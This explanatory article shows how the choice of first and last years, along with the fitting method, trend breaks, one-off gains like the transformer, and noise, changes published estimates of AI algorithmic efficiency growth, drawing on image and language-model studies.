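# How the choice of years changes estimated rates of AI algorithmic progress

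## Rates of algorithmic progress and the years they cover

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Forecasters use the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate how soon AI systems will reach a given ability. The rate is also a main input to the debate over whether AI that automates its own research would speed itself up. Most published rates come from fitting a line to a short, noisy record of past models. The slope depends on the sample window, the span of dates from which the observations come, so two analysts who choose different first or last years can get different rates from the same record.

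### Efficiency, effective compute and doubling time

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet-b0 could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for about 79% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test.

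The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here, because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. Anson Ho has since argued in a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that data may account for most of the gain.

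Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods 8 times as efficient as those of the reference date, the effective compute is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the old methods would have needed for the same result. Growth in physical compute and growth in efficiency therefore multiply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 2–6×, which together would make effective compute grow 10–30× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a figure of about 10× and describes it as conservative. Effective compute is a poor measure for distilled models, which are small models that learn from the output of a larger one, because they appear to need very little training compute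 if the larger model's compute is left out.

Doubling time is the time algorithmic progress alone takes to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for a fixed result. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2^(12/T), so 8 months gives about 2.8× a year, 16 months gives 1.7× and 4 months gives 8×. Conversely, a yearly multiple of m corresponds to a doubling time of T = 12 / log₂(m) months, so 10× a year means 3.6 months. Some authors prefer log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so 2.8× becomes 1.04.

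The relationship between doubling time and yearly multiple is far from linear, so an interval of a few months can cover a wide range of multiples when doubling times are short. Shortening the doubling time from 14 months to 12 raises the yearly multiple from 1.8× to 2×, but shortening it from 4 months to 2 raises the multiple from 8× to 64×.

Analysts fit their lines to the logarithm of compute. If the compute needed for some result falls by the same factor every year, a plot of the raw numbers drops steeply and then runs almost flat along the axis, and a straight line through it would respond mostly to the oldest, largest values. Logarithms turn equal factors into equal steps:

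log C(t) = log C(0) − g·t

Here C(t) is the compute needed at time t, and g is the rate of progress in log points a year. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / g. Logarithms also make errors easier to handle. Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two gives the same error in logarithms for a small model as for a huge one. Fitting a single straight line assumes that the rate stayed constant throughout the window.

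### Two ways of estimating the rate

The simpler method fits a line to the least compute needed for a fixed capability over time. An analyst picks a level of performance, collects the models that reach it, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier one. This running record is called a frontier series, as is a record of the highest scores to date. The rate of progress is the slope of log compute against release date, with its sign reversed.

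Records are rare, so a trend line drawn through them rests on few points. Hernandez and Brown's series has six models in seven years. Language models may provide even fewer points, because their training compute is often secret and benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, go out of use quickly. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year, but Ho doubts that it reflects real progress.

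The other method fits an equation to all the models at once, including those that set no record. It starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, or loss. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues (2024) make each parameter and each piece of text count for more over time by replacing N with N·exp(u(Y − Y₀)) and D with D·exp(v(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (u + v) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency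 every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

This approach can use hundreds of models, but its accuracy depends on the equation being fitted. The usual equation assumes one constant rate for the whole window. It also assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient on a given date, which is false. According to Ho's newsletter, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this second assumption could greatly bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth rates may be as much as nine times slower. Compute and algorithms have also improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

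Both methods also usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute in small and large training runs. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the factor can grow with scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older design for language models, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually comes from one old idea saving more compute as training runs get bigger.

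### Capability measures that stand in for efficiency

Both methods need data on training compute, which is often missing for recent models. Arguments about recent acceleration therefore rely on measures of capability, which require only test results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's scale of model capability, which combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because the best models score close to full marks within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a. The model's expected score is σ(a(c − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models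 on 38 benchmarks, which puts models on a common scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

An ECI point has no natural meaning, since the zero and unit size are conventions. The scale takes no account of speed, price or the compute behind a model, and it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning because the available benchmarks do. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images than their overall capability predicted.

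METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50%. Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points, but the tasks are largely software and research problems, so the measure leaves out most other kinds of work. It also doesn't account for the cost of training the model. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

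Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, carries the same information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published his company's own record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes that record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Using the same text keeps the series consistent, but a model's loss on OpenAI's code may differ from its loss on other writing.

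More importantly, loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so a loss series can show almost no change when they arrive.

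All three measures improve when developers simply spend more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write out the mixture for the time horizon, with every growth rate in log points:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The factor γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more effective compute, and is estimated at about 0.454. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every 7 months, or 1.19 log points a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives growth in effective compute of 2.62 log points a year. If physical compute grew 4× a year, it accounts for 1.39 log points, and the remaining 1.23 implies algorithmic progress of about 3.4× a year. If physical compute grew 5× a year, the implied algorithmic progress falls to about 2.7× a year.

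To tell whether a faster capability trend reflects faster algorithmic progress, an analyst must first subtract the effect of compute growth over the same years. The remainder can be much smaller than the overall trend. On the original scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and would have risen by roughly 0.3 with compute held fixed.

### Published rates by window

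The table gives central estimates as yearly multiples, with doubling times in brackets. One row gives the rate for inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. Gundlach and colleagues inferred this rate from the falling prices of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tadepalli (2026) uses it as his main measure of efficiency in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

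| Source | Years covered | What the rate measures | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training compute for AlexNet-level image classification | 1.7× (16 months) | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss on text | 2.7× (8.4 months) | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Gains from known innovations, extrapolated to frontier compute | 2.2× (10 months) | None given |
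| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time-horizon growth after subtracting compute growth | 3.5× (6.6 months) | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 2023–2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6× (4.6 months) | 1–50× (range across three model families) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, in Tadepalli | April 2024 to November 2025 | Inference compute for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2× (7.1 months) | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

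Even these intervals may be too narrow. Epoch AI lists a later calculation with updated data that widened the interval for the 2012–2023 language-model estimate to 1.5–64× but left the central figure at about 3×.

The table cannot establish that progress sped up in later windows, though it seems to show this, because the rows differ in method as well as in the years they cover. One row concerns images and the rest language models. Some leave out everything after pretraining, while others include part of it. Method alone can make a large difference. Two rows cover 2012–2023, but the first implies a total gain of more than 50,000-fold and the second about 7,000-fold. Most of the smaller figure comes from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Tadepalli calculates that without them the gain for the whole period is only 2.6-fold, or about 1.09× a year. To isolate the effect of the window,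 an analyst has to keep the models, the measure and the equation the same and change only the dates.

The returns to research, r, are the percentage increase in software efficiency from a one percent increase in cumulative research effort. In the standard model, fully automated research can accelerate itself if r is above 1. Analysts commonly estimate r by dividing the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of research effort, so a choice of years that changes the estimated rate of progress can also change the estimate of r.

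## How the first and last years move a fitted growth rate

Suppose an analyst has one figure for algorithmic efficiency a year, takes logarithms, and wants a single growth rate for the whole period. The endpoint estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them:

endpoint estimate = (y_last − y_first) / T

Here y is the logarithm of efficiency and T is the length of the sample window in years. The alternative is the slope of the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest possible sum of squared vertical distances to the observations:

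least-squares slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

In this formula, tᵢ is the date of observation i and t̄ is the average date. If efficiency grew at a constant rate and the data had no errors, the two estimates would give the same rate for any choice of years. Real series have errors, one-off gains and changes of pace, each of which makes the estimated rate depend on the years chosen.

### Why the outermost observations matter most

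The endpoint estimate depends only on the first and last observations, so nothing corrects it if either is abnormal. The ratio of the last value to the first equals the product of all the year-to-year ratios, as Geary (1970) discusses in *On Rate of Change Per Cent Per Annum*, but every value in between appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, and cancels out. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page also notes that endpoint rates ignore intermediate values. The Bank uses endpoint rates for some demographic indicators, such as population, and prefers least squares where a series is long enough.

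A least-squares fit weights each value by its distance from the average date, so the earliest and latest values affect the slope most. With 12 yearly observations from 2012 to 2023, the average date falls midway between the 2017 and 2018 observations. The 2023 value is 5.5 years from that date and the 2018 value is half a year from it, so an error in the 2023 value moves the slope 11 times as much as the same error in the 2018 value. The three earliest and three latest observations together have 75% of the total weight.

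The least-squares slope is also a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of observations, where each pair's weight is the square of the time between them (a theorem in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). In the 12-year example, the pair 2012 and 2023 counts 121 times as much as a pair one year apart. Pairs that include the first or last observation make up 32% of all pairs but have 52% of the weight.

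Least squares is still less sensitive to an error in the first or last observation than an estimate based on those two observations alone. If an analyst overestimates the efficiency of the 2023 model by a factor of two, the endpoint estimate rises by 0.063 log points a year and the least-squares slope by 0.027. This advantage disappears when there are only three evenly spaced observations, because the middle one falls on the average date and has no weight in the slope, making the two estimates identical.

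Uneven spacing can make a few early models even more influential. Ho and colleagues (2024) had relatively little data from before 2017. In a hypothetical dataset with one model a year for 2012–2017 and ten a year for 2018–2023, the average date is close to 2020, so a single 2012 model has 2.6 times as much influence on the slope as a single 2023 model.

### When the rate changes partway through

Observations near the ends of the window have the most influence on the slope, but growth rates near the ends have the least, because growth accumulates. A faster rate in the middle of the window raises every later observation relative to every earlier one, while a faster rate in the last few months raises only the last observation or two.

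Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, restates a theorem by Yitzhaki that makes this exact. When the true relationship is a curve, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes. The weight is greatest at the average date and falls to zero at both edges. At time t it equals

w(t) = E[t′ − t̄ | t′ > t] · P(t′ > t) / Var(t′)

where t′ stands for the date of a randomly chosen observation. For evenly spaced data, let u be the fraction of the window that has passed. The numerator becomes u(1 − u)/2 and the variance is 1/12, so

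w(u) = 6u(1 − u)

The fitted growth rate gives growth at the midpoint a weight of 1.5 and growth a tenth of the way from either end a weight of 0.54. The endpoint estimate gives every moment a weight of 1, because it is total growth divided by time.

Now suppose there is a trend break: the rate is g₁ until a fraction τ of the window has passed, and g₂ afterwards. Adding up the weights from τ to 1 gives the share of the new rate in the fitted slope:

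least-squares slope = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)(1 − τ)²(1 + 2τ)

endpoint estimate = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)(1 − τ)

Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2005), in *Spurious regression under broken trend stationarity*, found the same factor, (1 − τ)²(1 + 2τ), while studying how unrelated series with broken trends can seem related. The factor is exact only for a large number of observations.

If the break comes 80% of the way through, τ = 0.8 and the factor is 0.04 × 2.6, or about 0.10. Least squares therefore gives the new rate about 10% of the weight, while the endpoint estimate gives it 20%. With 11 yearly observations instead of a continuous record, least squares gives it slightly more, 13%. Both methods give the new rate half the weight if the break is at the midpoint, and least squares gives it more than the endpoint estimate does if the break is earlier.

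The next table applies the formulas to a made-up series in which efficiency doubles every year for eight years, then grows 8× a year for two years. The windows start in different years but all end at year 10.

| First year of window | Weight on new rate, least squares | Fitted rate per year, least squares | Weight on new rate, endpoints | Endpoint rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.3× | 20% | 2.6× |
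| 2 | 16% | 2.5× | 25% | 2.8× |
| 4 | 26% | 2.9× | 33% | 3.2× |
| 6 | 50% | 4× | 50% | 4× |
| 8 | 100% | 8× | 100% | 8× |

An analyst who starts at year 0 would report a doubling time of about 10 months, although efficiency is now doubling every 4 months. The 2.3× annual rate is calculated correctly, but it is misleading when a forecaster treats it as the current rate. According to the World Bank, a least-squares rate describes the whole period and doesn't necessarily match growth between any two dates within it.

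If the first year stays fixed, adding later years of data moves the fitted rate only slowly toward the new rate. In this example, the new rate has 3% of the weight in the least-squares slope one year after the break, 10% after two years, 26% after four, and 50% after eight.

### One-off gains

A level jump raises the series once and leaves the later growth rate alone. If efficiency jumps by J log points at fraction τ of a window T years long, it adds

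6τ(1 − τ)·J/T

to the least-squares slope. The endpoint estimate rises by J/T wherever the jump falls, provided it lies inside the window. A jump at the midpoint therefore adds 1.5·J/T to the least-squares slope, half as much again as its contribution to average growth. All the observations before it are low and all those after it are high, and the line has to tilt steeply to pass near both groups. Jumps in roughly the first or last fifth of the window count for less than J/T.

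The transformer, which replaced the LSTM as the main neural-network design in language modelling, is a rough example. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or 1.97 log points. Researchers introduced it in 2017, about halfway through the 2012–2023 window. If its gain is treated as a single jump at the midpoint, it adds about 0.27 log points a year (1.5 × 1.97/11) to the fitted rate. The fitted rate for the whole period is 0.99 log points a year, an 8.4-month doubling time, so one invention would account for more than a quarter of it. Without the jump, the rate would be 0.72, and the yearly multiple would fall from 2.7× to 2.1×. The 95% interval for the transformer's gain is 3.3× to 45.7×, which puts its contribution anywhere from 0.16 to 0.52 log points a year.

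A window that starts in 2018 drops this contribution, because every observation in it comes after the jump. For earlier starts, the contribution rises from 0.27 in 2012 to 0.31 in 2014, then falls to 0.28 in 2016 and 0.15 in 2017. It rises at first because a shorter window spreads the same jump over fewer years, which initially outweighs the effect of the jump moving closer to the edge of the window.

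The example is much simplified. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to unevenly spaced models, not a straight line to yearly ones, and developers took time to adopt the transformer. The gain also grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates it at about 77× at 2017 compute levels, and extrapolates to 352× at 2023 levels for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone. If the benefit kept growing as training runs grew, the transformer was partly a level jump and partly a trend break, and a window starting in 2018 would still include the trend break.

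Recent jumps have the largest effect on short windows. Suppose a series doubles every year and also has a one-off threefold gain a year before it ends. A fit to the last ten years gives a growth rate of 2.1× a year, while a fit to the last two years, with the jump at the midpoint, gives 4.6×. Two years later, a two-year fit would give 2× again.

Geodesists face the same problem when they use GPS to measure slow movements of the Earth's surface. Position records jump when earthquakes strike or technicians change equipment, and about a third of identified jumps have no known cause. *Detecting offsets in GPS time series* (Gazeaux, Williams and colleagues, 2013) cites two teams whose uplift rates for East Antarctica differed by about 2.1 mm a year. One team attributed about half of the difference to how each had handled the jumps. Gazeaux and colleagues also simulated up to 18 years of daily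 positions for 50 sites and asked specialists to find the jumps. Even the best solution could not detect jumps smaller than 5 mm. Those records had thousands of observations, while records of AI progress have dozens or hundreds, so an analyst is much less likely to be able to tell a jump from a change in slope.

### Window length and noise

If old data can hide the current rate, an obvious response is to use only recent data. The cost is precision. Let σ be the typical scatter of the observations around the true line, in log points. For n evenly spaced observations, the standard error of the least-squares slope is approximately

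σ·√(12/n) / T

Halving the window halves T and, if the number of models per year stays the same, also halves n. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

Suppose the true rate is 2.7× a year and individual observations are typically off by a factor of two. With 12 yearly observations, the range within two standard errors of the true rate is 2.4× to 3.0×. With six observations over five years, it is 1.9× to 3.8×. With three observations over two years, it is 1.0× to 7.2×, which includes almost no progress.

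More observations within the same years make the least-squares slope more precise, but the standard error of the endpoint estimate stays at σ·√2/T. Geary compared the two methods for evenly spaced data and found them equally precise with two or three observations. With 10 observations, the variance (squared standard error) of the endpoint estimate is 2.04 times that of the least-squares slope, and with 20 it is 3.68 times. For long series of n observations, the ratio is close to n/6.

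These formulas assume that the errors are independent. Models from the same research paper often share methods and quirks of measurement, so they add less information than the same number of independent models would. Ho and colleagues (2024) kept at most three models per paper in their main analysis for this reason. When they tried to estimate progress from non-transformers alone, which roughly halved their data, the central estimate of the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency is falling, so the smaller dataset was not enough to establish whether efficiency had risen or fallen.

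An analyst who wants the current rate thus has to choose between an outdated estimate and a noisy one. Pesaran and Timmermann describe the same trade-off in economic forecasting in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*. Data from before a break bias the forecasts but may reduce their variance. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006), they show that keeping some of the old data can be best even when a break has certainly occurred.

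The made-up series with a break at year 8 shows how this can happen if its yearly observations are again typically off by a factor of two. A window that starts at the break has three observations and no bias, and its typical error is 0.49 log points a year. The full ten-year window has very little noise but misses 87% of the change in rate. The two windows do equally well if the rate rises by 0.56 log points, for instance from 2× to 3.5× a year. For a rise of that size, a window that starts one or two years before the break beats both, with a typical error of about 0.35. For a smaller rise, the full window is closer to the truth on average than the shorter one, despite its bias. For a rise from 2× to 8×, the three recent observations alone do best.

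The best window therefore depends on the date and size of the break, which analysts don't know in practice. Formal tests can help locate a break, but they also require data.

### Why frontier series are especially exposed

A frontier series has few observations, and its last point is always the latest record. With six evenly spaced observations, the number Hernandez and Brown had, Geary's formulas give a standard error for the least-squares slope only about 15% smaller than for a slope calculated from the first and last points alone. Fitting a line to so few points therefore gives little protection against an unusual first or last value.

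In an endpoint estimate over T years, an error of a factor of k at one end multiplies the yearly rate by k^(1/T). If the last model in Hernandez and Brown's seven-year series had needed half as much compute, the rate would have been 1.9× a year instead of 1.7×. Over two years, a factor of two would raise any rate by 41%. Over one month, it would multiply the rate by 4,096, which is why the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 produced an implausible figure.

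The estimated rate also depends on the rule for choosing record models. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's algorithmic quality, meaning the part of its capability that training compute does not explain. They measured how fast this quality rose among the most capable models at each date, and then among the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, whatever their capability. The second group gave a substantially higher rate, about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

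A model is more likely to set an efficiency record if outsiders have underestimated its training compute or if it happened to do well on the test. Errors at the frontier therefore tend to exaggerate efficiency rather than average out to zero, as the standard formulas assume. An exaggerated record also excludes later models that beat the trend but not the record, which leaves even fewer points in the series. The fitted slope is too steep in a window that ends on such a record and too shallow in the next window if it starts there, so progress seems to have slowed.

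## Starting the series in 2012, 2017 or 2020

Most of the long-run evidence on algorithmic progress comes from two studies, one of image recognition from 2012 to 2019 and one of language models from 2012 to 2023. Both periods ended before reasoning models appeared, but forecasters still use the studies' rates, and both studies include enough detail to show how a later start changes the results.

### Image recognition

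Hernandez and Brown trained published networks with open-source code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. For EfficientNet-b0, they used its developers' figures. Six of the 16 networks held the record for least compute at some point. The table shows the yearly rate from each record model to EfficientNet-b0 in 2019, recalculated from the paper's compute figures and whole calendar years. The rates in the least-squares column are fitted to every record model from the starting one onwards.

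| Starting model | Year | Total gain by 2019 | Rate per year, endpoints | Rate per year, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 44× | 1.7× (15 months) | 1.7× (16 months) |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 10× | 1.6× (18 months) | 1.6× (18 months) |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 4× | 2.0× (12 months) | 1.7× (16 months) |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 2.2× | 1.5× (22 months) | 1.5× (22 months) |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 1.8× | 1.8× (14 months) | 1.8× (14 months) |

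The fit to all six models reproduces the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown reported. Starting the series later does not steadily raise or lower the rate. MobileNet and ShuffleNet both set records in 2017, and choosing between them changes the endpoint rate more than moving the start from 2012 to 2014 does.

Starting from a model that never held the efficiency record distorts the rate further. VGG-11, released in 2014, eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy. The gain from VGG-11 to 2019 is 61×, or 2.3× a year, compared with 1.6× a year from GoogLeNet, also released in 2014.

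Two training choices matter most for estimates that start in 2012, because any later start leaves AlexNet's training compute out of the calculation. First, AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44× to 30×, which lowers the annual rate since 2012 to 1.6×. Second, they smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step the network takes at each stage of training, for all the models they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

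A series that starts with a breakthrough also leaves out its gain. Earlier systems would have needed far more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy, if they could have reached it at all. Hernandez and Brown suspect that 44× greatly understates progress for this reason, and suggest that new capabilities might bring gains of 100× or more. If AlexNet brought a 100× gain, a series starting in 2011 would show a gain of 4,400× in eight years, or 2.9× a year.

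The machine translation figures end with a breakthrough, the transformer of 2017. The transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, to translate equally well, which is an efficiency gain of 3.9× a year. It needed 9 times less than GNMT, a 2016 system, which is a gain of 9× a year. The two comparisons differ in translation quality as well as start year, but both include the transformer's gain, and the shorter window spreads it over one year instead of three.

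For ImageNet, the choice of method has affected estimates more than the start year has. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes every doubling time in the table. Tadepalli uses the 9-month figure as one of his estimates of efficiency progress.

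### The 231 language models

Ho and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They had the loss, publication date, parameter count and dataset size for about 231 of them. The losses came from three standard collections of text: two drawn from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues then compared around 90 versions of the scaling law by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. They chose this one:

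L = A·exp(−a(Y − Y₀))/N^α + B·exp(−b(Y − Y₀))/D^β

N, D and Y mean the same as before. A and B vary between the text collections, while the other constants are shared. The formula has no term for irreducible loss because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely.

The rate of progress in parameter efficiency is a/α, and the rate in data efficiency is b/β. With the central estimates (a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036, β = 0.040), these are 0.06 and 0.90 log points a year. Effective compute therefore doubles in 0.693/0.96 years, or just under nine months. The published doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, is the median when Ho and colleagues refit the equation to resampled data. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero. When one comes out high in a refit, the other tends to come out low, so the combined rate is estimated more precisely than either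 of its parts.

Most changes to the equation moved the central estimate very little. Adding irreducible loss gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1, and pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave 7.8. Changing the sample had a much larger effect. Ho and colleagues tried counting text again each time a model trained on it, but they didn't know the number of passes for around 90 models. The doubling time was 3.5 months (about 11× a year) when they left those models out, and 9.1 months (about 2.5× a year) when they kept them and assumed a single pass.

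#### Testing for a change of rate

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up by letting the doubling time differ before and after the start of a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but said their test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

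The agreement between the five cutoffs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all five tests use almost the same data. For example, changing the cutoff from 2018 to 2019 only moves the 2018 models to the earlier group.

The result for 2017 could have several causes. Data from before 2017 are sparse, so a few old models could make the earlier rate look unusually slow. The transformer also appeared in 2017, and a one-time gain soon after a cutoff can look like a faster rate. However, a 2016 cutoff also puts the transformer in the later period, and that cutoff produced no pronounced difference. Excluding the transformers can't establish the cause, because the remaining data are too noisy.

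The test also differs from starting the series later because the early models stay in the fit and help determine the constants. Dropping them could change α and β as well as the time terms. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains that the rate of data-efficiency progress is b divided by β, so if β is too low, the rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04, about a ninth of that. Taken at face value, the experimental figure would cut the overall rate from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

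Whitfill suggests that the gap could come from selection. If developers with better algorithms choose to use less data, models trained on little data perform better than the equation predicts, so the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If those developers use more data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 93% when the correlation between data and unobserved algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

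Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and competing scaling laws have similar slopes over much of that range. Under this explanation too, a later start could change the rate, because the average training run in the sample would be larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own estimate.

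#### Starting from a particular model

Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler method of choosing a reference model and tracking the least compute needed to match it. By this measure, efficiency doubled every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM (1.7× a year), every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1×) and every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3×). Megatron-LM and GPT-2 both date from 2019, and the ranges of loss that counted as matching them overlapped, yet the GPT-2 rate is 2.5 times the Megatron-LM rate in log points. Few later models had both a similar loss and a known amount of compute, and Ho and colleagues did not rely on these series for their main result.

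The starting model also affects how much of the total improvement an analyst credits to algorithms. Ho and colleagues divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The next table gives the share credited to algorithms, which is the sum of the shares for parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The rest of the improvement came from larger models and more data.

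| Starting model | Share from algorithms up to GPT-2 | Up to GPT-3 | Up to Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | 25% | 19% | 22% |
| LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Transformer, 2018 | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues calculated these shares from an equation with a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the falling share in the GPT-3 column is not evidence of a slowdown. The share falls because the other factors grew faster. Developers greatly increased the size of their training runs around 2018 and 2019, and a series that starts in 2018 includes that increase but leaves out the earlier years, when compute grew more slowly. An analyst could therefore attribute either a fifth or a fourteenth of the improvement up to GPT-3 to algorithms without changing the estimate of how fast algorithms improved.

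### Gains that grow with compute

The start year matters partly because of noise, unusual first models and one-off gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason, which would remain even with perfect data: the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

The paper's authors trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. For each design they fitted a power law to the loss above an irreducible floor:

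L − L_floor = A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The estimated α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. It was 0.089 for a transformer without four of the improvements introduced after 2017, so those four barely changed α.

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to

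C^(α_T/α_L − 1) = C^0.39

where C is now the transformer's compute, and α_T and α_L are the exponents for the transformer and the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a relatively high loss and 29× at a lower one.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example of how this affects a time series. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst who measures efficiency against the LSTM would record a further tenfold gain, or about 1.4× a year, while one who measures it against the 2018 transformer would record no gain.

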